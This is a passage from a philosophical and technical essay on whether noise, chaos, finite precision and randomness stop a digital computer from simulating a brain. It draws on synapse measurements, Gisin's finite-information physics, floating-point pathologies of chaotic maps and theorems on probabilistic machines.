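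The proof shows that noise erases the network's information about earlier symbols. At each step, noise has at least a small chance, *c*, of putting the network into a state unrelated to its previous one. After *r* steps, the chance that any trace of the first symbol survives is at most (1 − *c*)ʳ. Suppose the network must be right at least 90% of the time, answering "yes" to at least 90% of the strings that begin with 0 and at most 10% of the others. It cannot do this once (1 − *c*)ʳ falls below 0.8, the difference between those two rates. This happens after 23 further symbols if *c* is 1%, and after about 223,000 if *c* is one in a million.

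The theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, so it does not imply that people forget how a sentence began. A laptop would also fail on such strings, because noise in its circuits has a tiny chance of flipping any stored bit. The two theorems rule out a noisy network of fixed size that hypercomputes by using digits far past the decimal point in its weights.

### How precise is a synapse?

How many digits survive depends on how much noise there is. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that if the noise is Gaussian, one sample of a varying quantity can carry at most

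½ log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits,

where *S* is the variance of the signal and *N* is the variance of the noise. Each extra bit requires *S*/*N* to be about four times larger, and a real number with infinitely many digits would require it to be infinite.

Neuroscientists have measured the noise in synapses by comparing pairs that connect the same axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, to the same dendrite, a branch that receives input. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of activity, so learning should have made them equally strong, and the difference between them indicates how noisy learning is. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked for such pairs in electron-microscope images of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from three rats. They measured the volume of the spine head, a small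 bulb on the dendrite whose size is closely related to the synapse's strength.

Bartol and colleagues found that the largest spine heads were about 60 times the size of the smallest, but within the 17 pairs they analysed, the standard deviation was typically only 8.3% of the average. Synapses from the same axon on *different* dendrites were no more alike than random pairs. From the size range and the variation within pairs, the researchers calculated about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. A stricter standard for telling two sizes apart gave 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

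We can put the same measurements into Shannon's formula. The noise is proportional to the size, so it is easier to work with the logarithm of the size. A 60-fold range is then ln 60 ≈ 4.09 wide. If the sizes are spread evenly over it, their variance is 4.09²/12 ≈ 1.40. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.083, so its variance is about 0.0069. The limit is therefore

½ log₂(1 + 1.40/0.0069) ≈ ½ log₂(204) ≈ 3.8 bits.

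This is less than 4.7 because Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinguishable even if an ideal observer would mistake one for the other 31% of the time. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat, Bartol and colleagues used a different method based on Shannon's theory and found 24 distinguishable sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

These estimates come from a few animals and one part of the brain. They could also be too low, since errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are. But *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's possible states gives only an upper bound on what a network can store and retrieve. A synapse also needs time to reach this precision. If it releases transmitter after one impulse in ten, averaging the randomness of release alone down to 8.3% would take about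 1,300 impulses, or nearly 22 minutes at one impulse per second.

Nerve impulses are also imprecise. *Attractive and In-Discrete* (Eliasmith, 2001) cites measurements of roughly three to seven bits of information per impulse. This limit comes from the neurons rather than the instruments, because the method does not require rounding the impulse times first.

A brain would need far more power to make its analog signals much more precise. Shannon's formula implies that getting eight more bits out of one analog signal with the same noise takes about 4⁸, or 65,536, times as much signal power, while a digital system can add eight more wires. At low precision, however, an analog component can be more efficient, because it can add two currents by joining two wires, where a digital chip needs many transistors. Sarpeshkar (1998) compares the resources each approach needs in *Analog Versus Digital*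 and concludes that the most efficient design mixes the two and spreads the information over many wires, each with moderate precision. Sarpeshkar thinks the brain probably works this way. If so, being partly analog makes the brain more efficient but doesn't give it access to digits far along in a real number's expansion.

### Noise as a defence of digital simulation

Eliasmith uses these measurements against philosophers who think that digital computers cannot capture cognition because the brain is continuous. One philosopher he criticizes, Paul Churchland, wrote in 1995 that digital machines face a "potentially severe limitation" because they can only approximate functions of real numbers. Eliasmith replies that if the exact time between two impulses mattered, each interval would have to convey infinite information. Since each interval conveys only a few bits, a suitable digital machine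 can represent everything that one neuron transmits to another.

Roman Poznanski objected that networks of neurons reduce noise, so noise should not limit what they represent. In *Discreteness and Relevance*, Eliasmith answers that reducing noise increases precision but leaves it finite. He does not claim that the brain's processes are discrete. A transistor is also continuous, but engineers can still describe a computer completely, as an information processor, in 0s and 1s.

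Chalmers gives a similar defence in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He finds it implausible that mental processes depend on the tenth decimal place of an analog quantity, because background noise would obscure differences that small. A digital simulation may not do exactly what a particular brain does on one occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. Chalmers thinks that is all a defender of artificial intelligence needs. He adds that noise prevents any physical system from reliably performing an exact continuous computation. This is a serious problem for anyone who says a mind requires such a computation, because brains could not perform it either.

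Chalmers accepts that his view would be wrong if our cognitive capacities depended on infinite precision, but the measurements of synapses and impulses are good evidence that they don't.

### Can noise be useful?

Noise can also help, although both defences treat it as an obstacle. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 1, and the input alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. Without noise, the neuron never fires. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the neuron fires about 16% of the time when the input is 0.8 and almost never when it is 0.2. The noise lets the neuron detect a signal it would otherwise miss, an effect called stochastic resonance. Bartol and colleagues suggest other possible benefits of unreliable synapses, such as saving energy, exploring a range of possible answers, and preventing the brain from fitting its memories too closely to past experience. In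 a thesis, Stukelj questions the common assumption that neural noise has no function.

This is a good objection to a simulation that rounds every synapse to one of 26 sizes and leaves out the noise. Such a simulation might do things no brain would, or fail to do things every brain does. But the programmer can add noise with the right size and statistics, and calculate with more digits than any synapse can hold. The neuron in the example needs its input to vary, but the variation does not need infinitely many digits. Whether the noise has to be truly random is a separate question.

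Another objection is that the noise argument concerns information, not experience. Someone could hold that experience depends on a brain's exact physical state, including digits the brain cannot use. Two people whose brains differed only in the fortieth digit of some voltage might then have different experiences, although neither could notice, report or remember the difference. Chalmers's point about noise does not exclude this, since it concerns cognitive functioning. He relies on a further argument, about replacing neurons with digital parts, to get from functioning to experience.

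No experiment could refute the view that unusable digits affect experience. But noise constantly changes the fortieth digit of any quantity in the brain, so if experience depended on that digit, it would constantly change too, with no effect on anything we think or say. If experience did not depend on it, a simulation could use any value for that digit. A computational functionalist has a further reason to reject the view, because these digits make no difference to any computation the brain reliably performs. A theorist could instead require the brain's quantities to be continuous, whatever their digits are, but that requirement would be about how a system works and not about its precision.

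### Gisin's case against infinite digits

The noise argument allows that distant digits exist and holds only that brains cannot use them. Gisin thinks that they do not exist. Gisin (2018) argues in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* roughly as follows:

1. A finite volume of space can contain only a finite amount of information.
2. Almost every real number is uncomputable, and so contains an infinite amount of information.
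3. So real numbers do not describe the exact position of, say, a marble's centre of mass. They are only a useful tool.

Gisin supports the first premise with the Bekenstein bound, a result from black hole physics. Storing information takes energy, and enough energy in a small enough space would form a black hole. He also argues, more simply, that every stored bit takes up some space.

Gisin proposes an alternative to classical mechanics that keeps the same equations but uses numbers with finite information. Van der Lugt (2020) explains the details, which Gisin worked out with Flavio Del Santo, in *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics*. Each binary digit has a propensity, a fraction between 0 and 1 that measures its tendency to become a 1. Digits with propensity 0 or 1 are already settled, and sufficiently distant digits have propensity ½, so they are completely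 open. A digit with propensity *q* contains 1 − *H*(*q*) bits of information, where

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*),

and the total over all digits must be finite. For example, suppose a quantity has three settled digits, then digits with propensities 0.8 and 0.6, and then only ½s. It contains 3 + 0.28 + 0.03 + 0 + 0 + …, or about 3.3 bits. As time passes, the open digits take on definite values by chance.

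Critics found a problem with treating the digits as independent. Del Santo and Gisin changed the definition, although *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"* (2020) leaves open some questions about the new version. In *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026), Del Santo returned to the idea that space holds finite information.

Van der Lugt argues that no measurement could decide between Gisin's theory and the usual one, because measuring a digit makes it physically relevant, and relevant digits have definite values in both theories. He also doubts the evidence for the first premise. The Bekenstein bound limits entropy, but physicists usually calculate a continuous system's entropy by first dividing its possible states into small regions, which already discards the distant digits. Stored bits do take up room, but this is a fact about records that people make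 and doesn't show how much information it would take to describe a marble completely.

Kwok (2020) objects in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* that Gisin confuses a length with the number that represents it. A pencil's length is physically real, but the number changes when we switch from centimetres to inches, so the number's infinite digits need not be a feature of the pencil. This is right about any single length, but the ratio of the pencil's length to a desk's is the same in all units, and it could have infinitely many digits with no pattern. Kwok leaves open whether a definite length contains infinite information.

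If Gisin is right, consciousness cannot require exact real numbers, because brains do not contain any. But his theory makes even classical physics partly random, so a simulation would need to imitate chance.

Another reply to Gisin is that we should believe in whatever our best theories require, and that physics requires the continuum. *Is there a physical continuum?* (2021) notes that real numbers made differential calculus possible and that perhaps every physical theory since Newton has relied on them or their extensions. *Some Reflections on the Status of Conventional Quantum Theory* describes real and complex numbers as a basic feature of every approach to quantum theory, but warns that they may be unsuitable for a quantum theory of gravity.

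However, *Some Possible Roles for Topos Theory in Quantum Theory and Quantum Gravity* points out that the success of these theories may show only that the continuum is a useful instrument. Gisin similarly observes in *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) that ordinary mathematics and mathematics limited to finite information always agree on the results of calculations. Van der Lugt adds that physics may need a continuum but not one made of exact points, since mathematicians can also build one from shrinking intervals. In *Struggles with the Continuum*, Baez (2016) surveys the problems the continuum creates even within theories that make successful predictions.

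If physicists never find a good replacement for real numbers, that would be some reason to think Gisin is wrong about space and matter, but not that brains use the distant digits. For example, an engineer's equations treat the pressure in a water pipe as a real number, but the engineer needs only three digits to choose the pipe.

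## What "simulated to arbitrary accuracy" means for chaotic systems

According to the noise argument, distant digits don't matter because the noise in a brain is much larger than they are. But in a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially, so a change in the fortieth digit of a voltage now could change the first digit later. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with rounded numbers from a printout and got completely different weather. Digital computers constantly round numbers, so they may seem unable to simulate a chaotic brain.

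Whether it can depends on what the simulation has to match. A trajectory is the series of states that a system goes through from a given start. For the weather, one might want to match:

1. one trajectory for a set time, such as what the atmosphere will do over the next month, given its exact state now;
2. one trajectory for ever;
3. long-run statistics, such as how often it rains in July;
4. a possible trajectory, meaning weather that the atmosphere could have, whether or not it ever does.

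Simulating a system to arbitrary accuracy usually means keeping the error in a single trajectory within any chosen bound for a set time. The number of digits needed can depend on both the bound and the length of time. A stronger standard would require that, for each error bound, one fixed number of digits be enough for every length of time. Simulations of the chaotic systems that scientists usually study can meet the usual standard but not the stronger one, because any fixed rounding error eventually grows too large. A program can still keep the error within the bound by adding digits as it runs, if it can obtain more digits of the starting state.

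Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, state the weaker form of the Church–Turing thesis for physical systems: a Turing machine can simulate the system over any fixed period, given the starting conditions to any precision and random bits where necessary. Brains live for a finite time, so a functionalist doesn't need the stronger claim.

### How many digits chaos uses up

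The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. On average, a small starting difference δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time *t*. To keep the error below ε until time *T*, we therefore need

δe^(λ*T*) ≤ ε, or δ ≤ εe^(−λ*T*).

Storing a number to *n* decimal places gives an error of about 10⁻ⁿ. Putting this in place of δ and taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ log₁₀(1/ε) + λ*T*/ln 10 ≈ log₁₀(1/ε) + 0.43λ*T*.

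The term log₁₀(1/ε) is the number of digits we want to be right at the end, and 0.43λ*T* is the number of extra digits we need because of chaos. Although the errors grow exponentially, the number of extra digits grows only in proportion to the simulated time.

In *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, Kehlet and Logg (2013) measured how many digits of precision it takes to solve three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a simple model of moving air. They found that errors grow on average by a factor of about 10^(0.388*t*) by time *t*, so each extra digit keeps the solution accurate for about 2.5 more units of time. Ordinary software uses 16 digits, which keeps the solution accurate until about time 40. Lorenz computed solutions up to time 60 with only about six digits, but they could not have been accurate much beyond time 25. Kehlet and Logg used 420 digits to reach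 time 1,000, by which point a starting error had grown by a factor of about 10³⁸⁸. Taking smaller time steps cannot replace extra digits, and beyond a certain point it makes the result worse, because every step adds a rounding error.

Other researchers have used extra digits to study three bodies moving under gravity, another chaotic system. *On the periodic solutions of the three-body problem* describes a method that reduces rounding and time-step errors as far as necessary to give reliable trajectories over any finite time. Two researchers used it to find 695 families of repeating orbits for three equal masses.

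Chaos makes real weather hard to predict because nobody could measure the atmosphere to 388 digits. But that is a limit on our knowledge of the starting state. Simulability requires only that some simulation would match the system if given that state accurately enough, and that a small enough change at the start makes only a small difference over the time span. The uncomputable wave of Pour-El and Richards fails the second condition if we measure it at exact points, but chaotic systems such as Lorenz's meet it.

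A simulation could in principle match one brain's trajectory for a lifetime, but there is no practical hope of doing it. Suppose that differences in a brain's state doubled every ten milliseconds. To follow the brain for 80 years, a simulation would need about 250 billion extra bits of precision, or 32 gigabytes, for each quantity. It would also need a record of all the noise that affected the brain in that time.

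### A map that runs out of digits

The doubling map, also called the Bernoulli map, takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and keeps only the fraction:

*x* → 2*x* mod 1.

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping the fraction deletes whatever is now in front of the point. For example, 11/16 is 0.1011 in binary, and the map takes it through

0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0.

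Each step uses up one bit. To know *x* to *b* bits after *T* steps, we have to start with *b* + *T* bits.

Almost every real number has binary digits that never run out and show no pattern. A trajectory that starts from such a number spends equal time in all intervals of equal length. But a computer stores only finitely many digits, and after them the map brings in only zeros, so every run reaches 0 and stays there.

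Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, give 23 steps to reach 0 in single precision, a standard 32-bit format that stores 23 binary digits after the leading one. Coveney (2019), in *Reproducibility, Computability and the Scientific Method*, gives 52 for double precision. Numbers very close to 0 take longer, because the format can store them with many zeros in front. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed every starting value in single precision and found that all had reached 0 after 149 steps. The long-run average of *x* should be 1/2, but the computer gives 0.

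Li had already described this collapse in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, and had warned that the result does not carry over directly to most other chaotic systems. Boghosian and colleagues extended the work by replacing the 2 with other multipliers. Single precision has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so they could study all of them. Because there are finitely many, every run must eventually enter a repeating cycle. They found all the cycles and worked out what fraction of starting points leads to each. This gave them the averages that infinitely many, infinitely long runs would produce, which they compared with the exact averages of *x*, *x*² and so on up to *x*¹⁰⁰.

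| Multiplier | Result in single precision |
|---|---|
| Even whole numbers | Every run ends at 0 |
| Odd whole numbers | Small errors, but about 100 times larger than rounding alone would cause |
| 5/4 | Errors of up to about 2.5% |
| 3/2 | Errors of up to about 7.5% |
| 4/3 | Errors of up to about 14% |

The errors were larger when the longest cycle was shorter. For 4/3, the longest cycle had only 3,567 steps. The results for fractions are worrying because they look plausible to anyone who does not know the exact answer.

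Boghosian and colleagues calculated these errors only for single precision, but inferred that more digits would be unlikely to help. Any binary format of fixed length contains only fractions whose denominators are powers of two. It cannot contain 1/3 or 2/3, for example, so it misses the cycle in which the doubling map alternates between them. Coveney says in Physics World's *Computational 'pathology' could hamper climate and fusion simulations* that even quadruple precision would make no difference. *Sharkovskii's theorem and the limits of digital computers* (2024) makes the more general point that no finite set of numbers can reproduce every property of a chaotic system. This is true because a chaotic system can have cycles of unlimited length, which a finite set of numbers cannot contain.

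### Do more digits help?

In *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*, Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in several number formats. For every multiplier they tested between 1 and 2, except 2 itself, higher precision brought the simulated statistics closer to the exact ones. The 14% error found in single precision therefore does not persist at every precision.

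Even multipliers are different because the computer makes no rounding errors with them. Doubling a binary number and subtracting 1 are both exact, so nothing replaces the digits that the map deletes. When Klöwer and colleagues used a format in which the subtraction causes rounding errors, the doubling map did not collapse, and its statistics were much closer to the correct ones.

Klöwer and colleagues also found that cycles become much longer as a system gains variables. In a simple model of the atmosphere with 16-bit numbers, the longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables and about 33 billion with nine. If the trend continued, a model with a million variables would have cycles of around 10^100,000 steps. A detailed brain simulation would have far more than a million variables, so it would probably never repeat in practice. Its statistics could still be wrong, and Klöwer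 and colleagues say it is unclear how far such large simulations depart from the continuous system.

Extra digits don't always make a simulation more accurate. Ah-Weng and Coveney tested the logistic map, *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), and found that its long-run error was about 0.016 with 23 bits but 0.097 with 24. With 24 bits, its statistics were most accurate after 95 steps, when the error was about 200 times smaller than in an endless run. Many short runs of a chaotic simulation may therefore give better statistics than one long run.

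All these errors come from fixing the number of digits in advance. Most scientific software does this, but a Turing machine has an unlimited tape and can keep adding digits. *Dynamical systems, simulation, abstract computation* (2011) calls the usual approach "naive" and contrasts it with rigorous simulation, in which the program can obtain the starting point and the rule to any accuracy.

A program can even run the doubling map without error. Saito and Yamaguchi (2017), in *Pseudorandom number generator based on the Bernoulli map on cubic algebraic integers*, store the number *x* as a cubic equation that has *x* as a solution. For example, *x*³ + *x* − 1 = 0 has one real solution, about 0.682. The map takes this to 2 × 0.682 − 1, or about 0.365, which is the real solution of *x*³ + 3*x*² + 7*x* − 3 = 0. The program calculates the new whole-number coefficients 3, 7 and −3 directly from the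 old ones, so it never rounds. The solution is irrational, so its digits never end. The coefficients get longer as the run continues, so the program needs more and more memory.

The sequences Saito and Yamaguchi produced this way passed 238 of the 240 randomness tests in one standard set and all 319 in another. Mathematicians widely believe that the digits of such numbers have the right long-run statistics, but nobody has proved it.

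A simpler method keeps a fixed number of digits and adds a random one at each step. The program moves the digits to the left as before, but fills the empty last place with the result of a fair coin toss instead of a zero. Suppose it stores three digits, starts with 0.101 and tosses 1, 0 and 0. The stored number goes through

0.101 → 0.011 → 0.110 → 0.100.

These are the first three digits that the doubling map would give if it started from 0.101100…. The coin tosses supply the later digits of the starting point when the program needs them. Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020) explain in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* that the binary digits of a randomly chosen real number are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So if the first three digits are random too, the program reproduces the statistics of the doubling map exactly, to three digits,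 for as long as it runs. It always follows a possible trajectory, although which one is not fixed in advance. Gisin's version of physics works in much the same way, since a distant digit has no definite value until chance determines it.

### When a true trajectory stays near the computed one

Even a program that rounds at every step can follow a possible trajectory closely. Suppose it computes the doubling map with a small error *e*ₙ at each step, so that

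*y*ₙ₊₁ = 2*y*ₙ + *e*ₙ,

and suppose that no error is larger than ε. (We can ignore the step of keeping the fraction if we measure distances around a circle on which 0 and 1 are the same point.) Now consider the exact trajectory that starts from

*x*₀ = *y*₀ + *e*₀/2 + *e*₁/4 + *e*₂/8 + …

Doubling this gives

*x*₁ = 2*y*₀ + *e*₀ + *e*₁/2 + *e*₂/4 + … = *y*₁ + *e*₁/2 + *e*₂/4 + …

So *x*₁ is related to *y*₁ in the same way as *x*₀ was to *y*₀, and the pattern continues at every step. The difference between *x*ₙ and *y*ₙ is never more than ε(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is ε. The exact trajectory from *x*₀ therefore stays within ε of the computed one forever, although the exact trajectory from *y*₀ may soon move away from it.

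Mathematicians call this shadowing. They have proved that it lasts forever in uniformly hyperbolic systems, where, roughly speaking, every direction either stretches or shrinks small differences at a steady rate. In other systems, a true trajectory may stay close to the computed one only for a while. *Obstructions to shadowing when a Lyapunov exponent fluctuates about zero* studies systems in which some direction alternates between stretching and shrinking, so there may be no true trajectory near the computed one.

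Another limitation of shadowing is that the true trajectory may be very unusual. When a computer runs the doubling map and reaches 0, it has followed an exact trajectory of the map from a starting point whose binary digits end in zeros. Boghosian and colleagues therefore say that shadowing does not protect against the errors they found. Chandramoorthy and Wang give less obvious examples. In one, each binary digit of the starting point is more likely than not to repeat the digit before it. The trajectory never settles into a cycle and looks chaotic, but it spends too much time in one half of the range. They prove that in some systems, the trajectories that shadow those of a slightly altered system are almost always atypical in this way.

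*Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) treats this problem as less serious. In one example, every computed trajectory ends in a cycle and almost no true one does, yet the computed statistics are "not terrible approximations". For a simulated brain, shadowing would show only that some brain could behave like this. To find out whether that behaviour was typical, one would have to compare the simulation's statistics with those of real brains.

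### Noise can make long-run behaviour computable

Long-run statistics are often easier to work out than a trajectory. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next July may still know how often it rains in July. But some systems have long-run statistics that no Turing machine can compute. According to Braverman and colleagues, mathematicians usually prove this by showing that a system can simulate any Turing machine, so its long-run behavior depends on whether some program halts.

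This can happen even in very simple systems. In *Ulam meets Turing*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2025) proved that for some computable values of *a* in the logistic map *x* → *ax*(1 − *x*), almost every starting point leads to the same long-run statistics, and no Turing machine can compute those statistics. A Turing machine can still compute any finite stretch of a trajectory from a computable starting point.

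Another result suggests that such cases are exceptional. In *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) start each map at 1/2 and write down 0 or 1 at every step, depending on which half of the range *x* is in. They ask whether a given pattern of 0s and 1s ever appears. For some values of *a*, this is as hard as the halting problem. The maps with these values are all chaotic, but a randomly chosen *a* has zero probability of giving one of them. For almost every *a*, an algorithm with access to the digits of *a* can answer quickly.

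A little noise makes a trajectory harder to predict, but Braverman and colleagues proved that it can remove the obstacle to computing a system's long-run statistics. In their model, a system has finitely many variables, each with a limited range, and changes in steps. After each step, noise moves it to a random point within a small distance of where it would have been. For almost every size of that distance, all the basic long-run distributions of the noisy system are computable. As with analog neural networks, noise removes the precision needed to imitate an endless tape. If the noise is Gaussian and the rule meets some further conditions, the computation is also reasonably fast.

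They conjecture that noise removes uncomputability from every system with finitely many variables. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory could resist noise, but it would need infinitely many variables. The theorem covers simplified models and doesn't apply directly to a brain, which changes continuously and never settles into a fixed long-run pattern. But a brain has finite resources and constant noise, which is a good reason to doubt that its statistics are uncomputable.

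### Predicting a brain or producing a mind

Some writers use the difficulty of simulating chaos as an argument against digital minds. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, Highfield (2026), a science writer and co-author of Coveney's, cites the study by Boghosian and colleagues. Highfield argues that brains are full of chaotic processes, that a digital simulation of chaos can turn into something quite different from the original, and that extra digits do not prevent this. If consciousness depends on faithfully reproducing the dynamics of a living brain, Highfield sees no reason to assume that a digital machine could do it.

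The claim about extra digits is true for the doubling map at any fixed precision, but Highfield extends it to typical multipliers, where the results of Klöwer and colleagues contradict it. The doubling map is also a poor model of a brain. It collapses on a computer because the arithmetic is exact and no new digits enter, whereas noise constantly enters a brain. A programmer can add noise to a simulated brain, just as the coin tosses add digits to the doubling map. Highfield's warning is a good reason to check the statistics of a brain simulation, especially at low precision, but it doesn't show that the simulation must fail.

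Coveney has suggested analog computation as a possible remedy. An analog computer would not collapse to 0 as the digital one does, because its noise would keep introducing new differences. But that noise would also push it away from any given trajectory, so it could not reproduce a particular brain's future either.

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made a broader argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. It concerns intelligence, not consciousness. They start from complex systems that are chaotic, draw energy from outside, and keep changing their parts and boundaries. They claim that no computer can model such a system adequately, meaning accurately enough to build or emulate it for the purpose in hand. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, finds two arguments in their work. The coping argument goes roughly like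 this:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by adequately modelling some of these systems.
4. So brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith think people cope because their brains and surroundings continually affect each other in ways that no computer could model. Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and replies that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather and the stock market, people don't cope. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means muddling through, a computer could do that too, using rules of thumb.

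The emulation argument applies the same idea to the brain itself:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. Brains are systems of this kind.
3. If no computer can adequately model a brain, no computer can emulate one well enough.
4. If no computer can emulate a brain well enough, brains are not computers.
5. So brains are not computers.

Simon answers that "emulate" could mean two things. It could mean predicting everything that one particular brain will do. Chaos may well make this impossible, but then premise 4 is false, because a system can be a computer even if nobody can predict it. For example, an artificial neural network runs on a computer, yet nobody could make a copy that always behaved the same way without knowing its exact connection strengths. "Emulate" could also mean producing a mind of the same type, but then premise 3 is false. Meteorologists can't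 predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do.

One could also question the premise Simon grants. If an adequate model has to predict a system without fully simulating it, then some computer programs have no adequate model either. Simon mentions the Game of Life, which has simple rules but whose future can often be found only by running it. So the lack of an adequate model in this sense would not show that a brain is beyond computation.

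Simon adds that a digital mind need not even behave exactly like a human one. The SP-1200, a drum machine from the 1980s, forces every beat onto a grid and so cannot reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but people still make music with it. This comparison works better for intelligence than for consciousness, because we can hear that the SP-1200 makes music and test whether a machine solves problems, but we have no agreed test of whether a simulation feels anything. Simon's distinction shows that a digital mind need not copy one brain's future, but it doesn't settle which features a system must share with a brain to be conscious.

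People who hope to upload their minds want to survive as themselves, so they may want more than a mind of the same type. But Chalmers's point about noise applies here too, because a simulation that diverged from the original brain could still be doing something that brain might have done.

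## Randomness and quantum physics: what a deterministic machine can imitate

A simulation of a noisy or chaotic brain needs random numbers, either to reproduce the noise in synapses or to stand in for digits beyond the computer's precision. A Turing machine has no source of randomness, because its table of rules fixes every step. If brains depend on chance, a Turing machine can only imitate that chance, and how good the imitation is depends on what we mean by "random".

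### Chance, patternlessness and ignorance

"Random" can describe a process, a sequence or an outcome. A process involves chance if its present state and the laws of nature do not determine what happens next, as most physicists believe of radioactive decay. An infinite sequence is algorithmically random if it has no computable pattern, which roughly means that no program much shorter than the first *n* digits can print them, whatever *n* is. An outcome is unpredictable for an observer who cannot work it out in advance with the information and computing power they have.

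A sequence can have some of these properties and lack others. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, which is a simple pattern produced by chance. An encrypted message is unpredictable to an eavesdropper but not to someone who has the key. The probability that a program chosen by coin tosses will halt is a fixed number, so its digits do not depend on chance, but Gregory Chaitin proved that they are algorithmically random.

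Even a sequence with perfectly uniform statistics may be computable. Champernowne's sequence, made by writing the whole numbers one after another, contains every block of digits as often as fair tosses would, but a short program can print it. *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2012) uses this example to show that uniform statistics and unpredictability are independent. It adds that no sequence is perfectly random, because every sequence has patterns of some kind.

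### What a coin adds to a Turing machine

A fair coin tossed forever will almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine can print. The tosses give the binary digits of a randomly chosen real number, and almost all real numbers are uncomputable.

A coin may therefore look like a cheap hypercomputer. But in 1956 de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, proved that a machine with a fair coin can list only those sets that an ordinary machine can list. The same is true of functions. Suppose that a machine *M* uses a fair coin and, for every input *x*, outputs the right value *f*(*x*) with a probability greater than 1/2. A Turing machine can then compute *f* without a coin:

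1. Start with *n* = 1.
2. Run *M* on *x* for *n* steps with every possible sequence of *n* tosses. There are 2ⁿ of them.
3. If more than half of these runs have given the same answer, output that answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to *n* and go back to step 2.

As *n* grows, the share of runs that have given the right answer rises towards the probability that *M* is right. That probability is more than 1/2, so the share eventually passes 1/2. The wrong answers together have a probability of less than 1/2, so none of them can ever be the answer of a majority of runs. With three tosses, for example, there are eight runs, and the machine stops if five of them agree.

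The coin machine could not solve the halting problem even if it were allowed to fail most of the time. Suppose it had a 1% chance of printing the complete list of correct answers. A theorem about probabilities on infinite sequences implies that, after some finite run of tosses, its chance of success would exceed one half. A programmer could build those tosses into a program that, for each question, chose the answer produced by more than half of the possible continuations. A Turing machine could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any chance above zero.

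In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the 1956 paper, Phillips says the result seems like nonsense because the coin's own output is almost certainly uncomputable. The result and this claim about the coin are both true, because computing a function means getting the same values every time. A machine that copies its tosses onto the tape will almost certainly print an uncomputable sequence, but it will print a different one on each run, and it has no chance of printing any particular sequence specified beforehand.

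*Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022) asks whether a system that undergoes repeated quantum collapse can produce sequences that no Turing machine can compute. If collapse is random, the system almost certainly can, given unlimited time. A repeatedly tossed coin can too, but producing such sequences doesn't enable either one to answer a question that a Turing machine could not.

The theorem has an exception when the coin's probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. A machine can then estimate that number by counting heads, and so list sets that no Turing machine can. But reading *k* binary digits takes roughly 4ᵏ tosses, so 58 digits would take more than 10¹⁸ years at a billion tosses per second. Davis's complaint also applies again, since somebody would have to make a coin with exactly the right bias.

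The theorem also doesn't cover speed, as de Leeuw and colleagues warned. Random choices can make a program much simpler or faster even if they don't let it compute anything new.

### What pseudo-random numbers preserve

Computers usually imitate chance with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. A very simple one multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives

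7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then returns to 7. Every number from 0 to 15 appears equally often, so the average is right. But odd and even numbers alternate, which fair draws would almost never do for long, and the sequence repeats after 16 steps.

The generators that cryptographers use have no such visible patterns. One might expand a 256-bit seed into a million bits that pass every practical test. But it can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences that a million coin flips could, and anyone who learns the seed can predict the whole output. A test that tried every seed would expose the generator, but 2²⁵⁶ is about 10⁷⁷, and a computer that checked a billion billion seeds per second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10³⁶. Cryptographers rely on there being no much faster method, for which they have good evidence but no proof.

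So if we replaced a brain's noise with the output of such a generator, the brain's behaviour could change noticeably only if the brain in effect ran a test that the generator fails. It would be very surprising if neurons happened to run such a test, since cryptographers cannot devise one.

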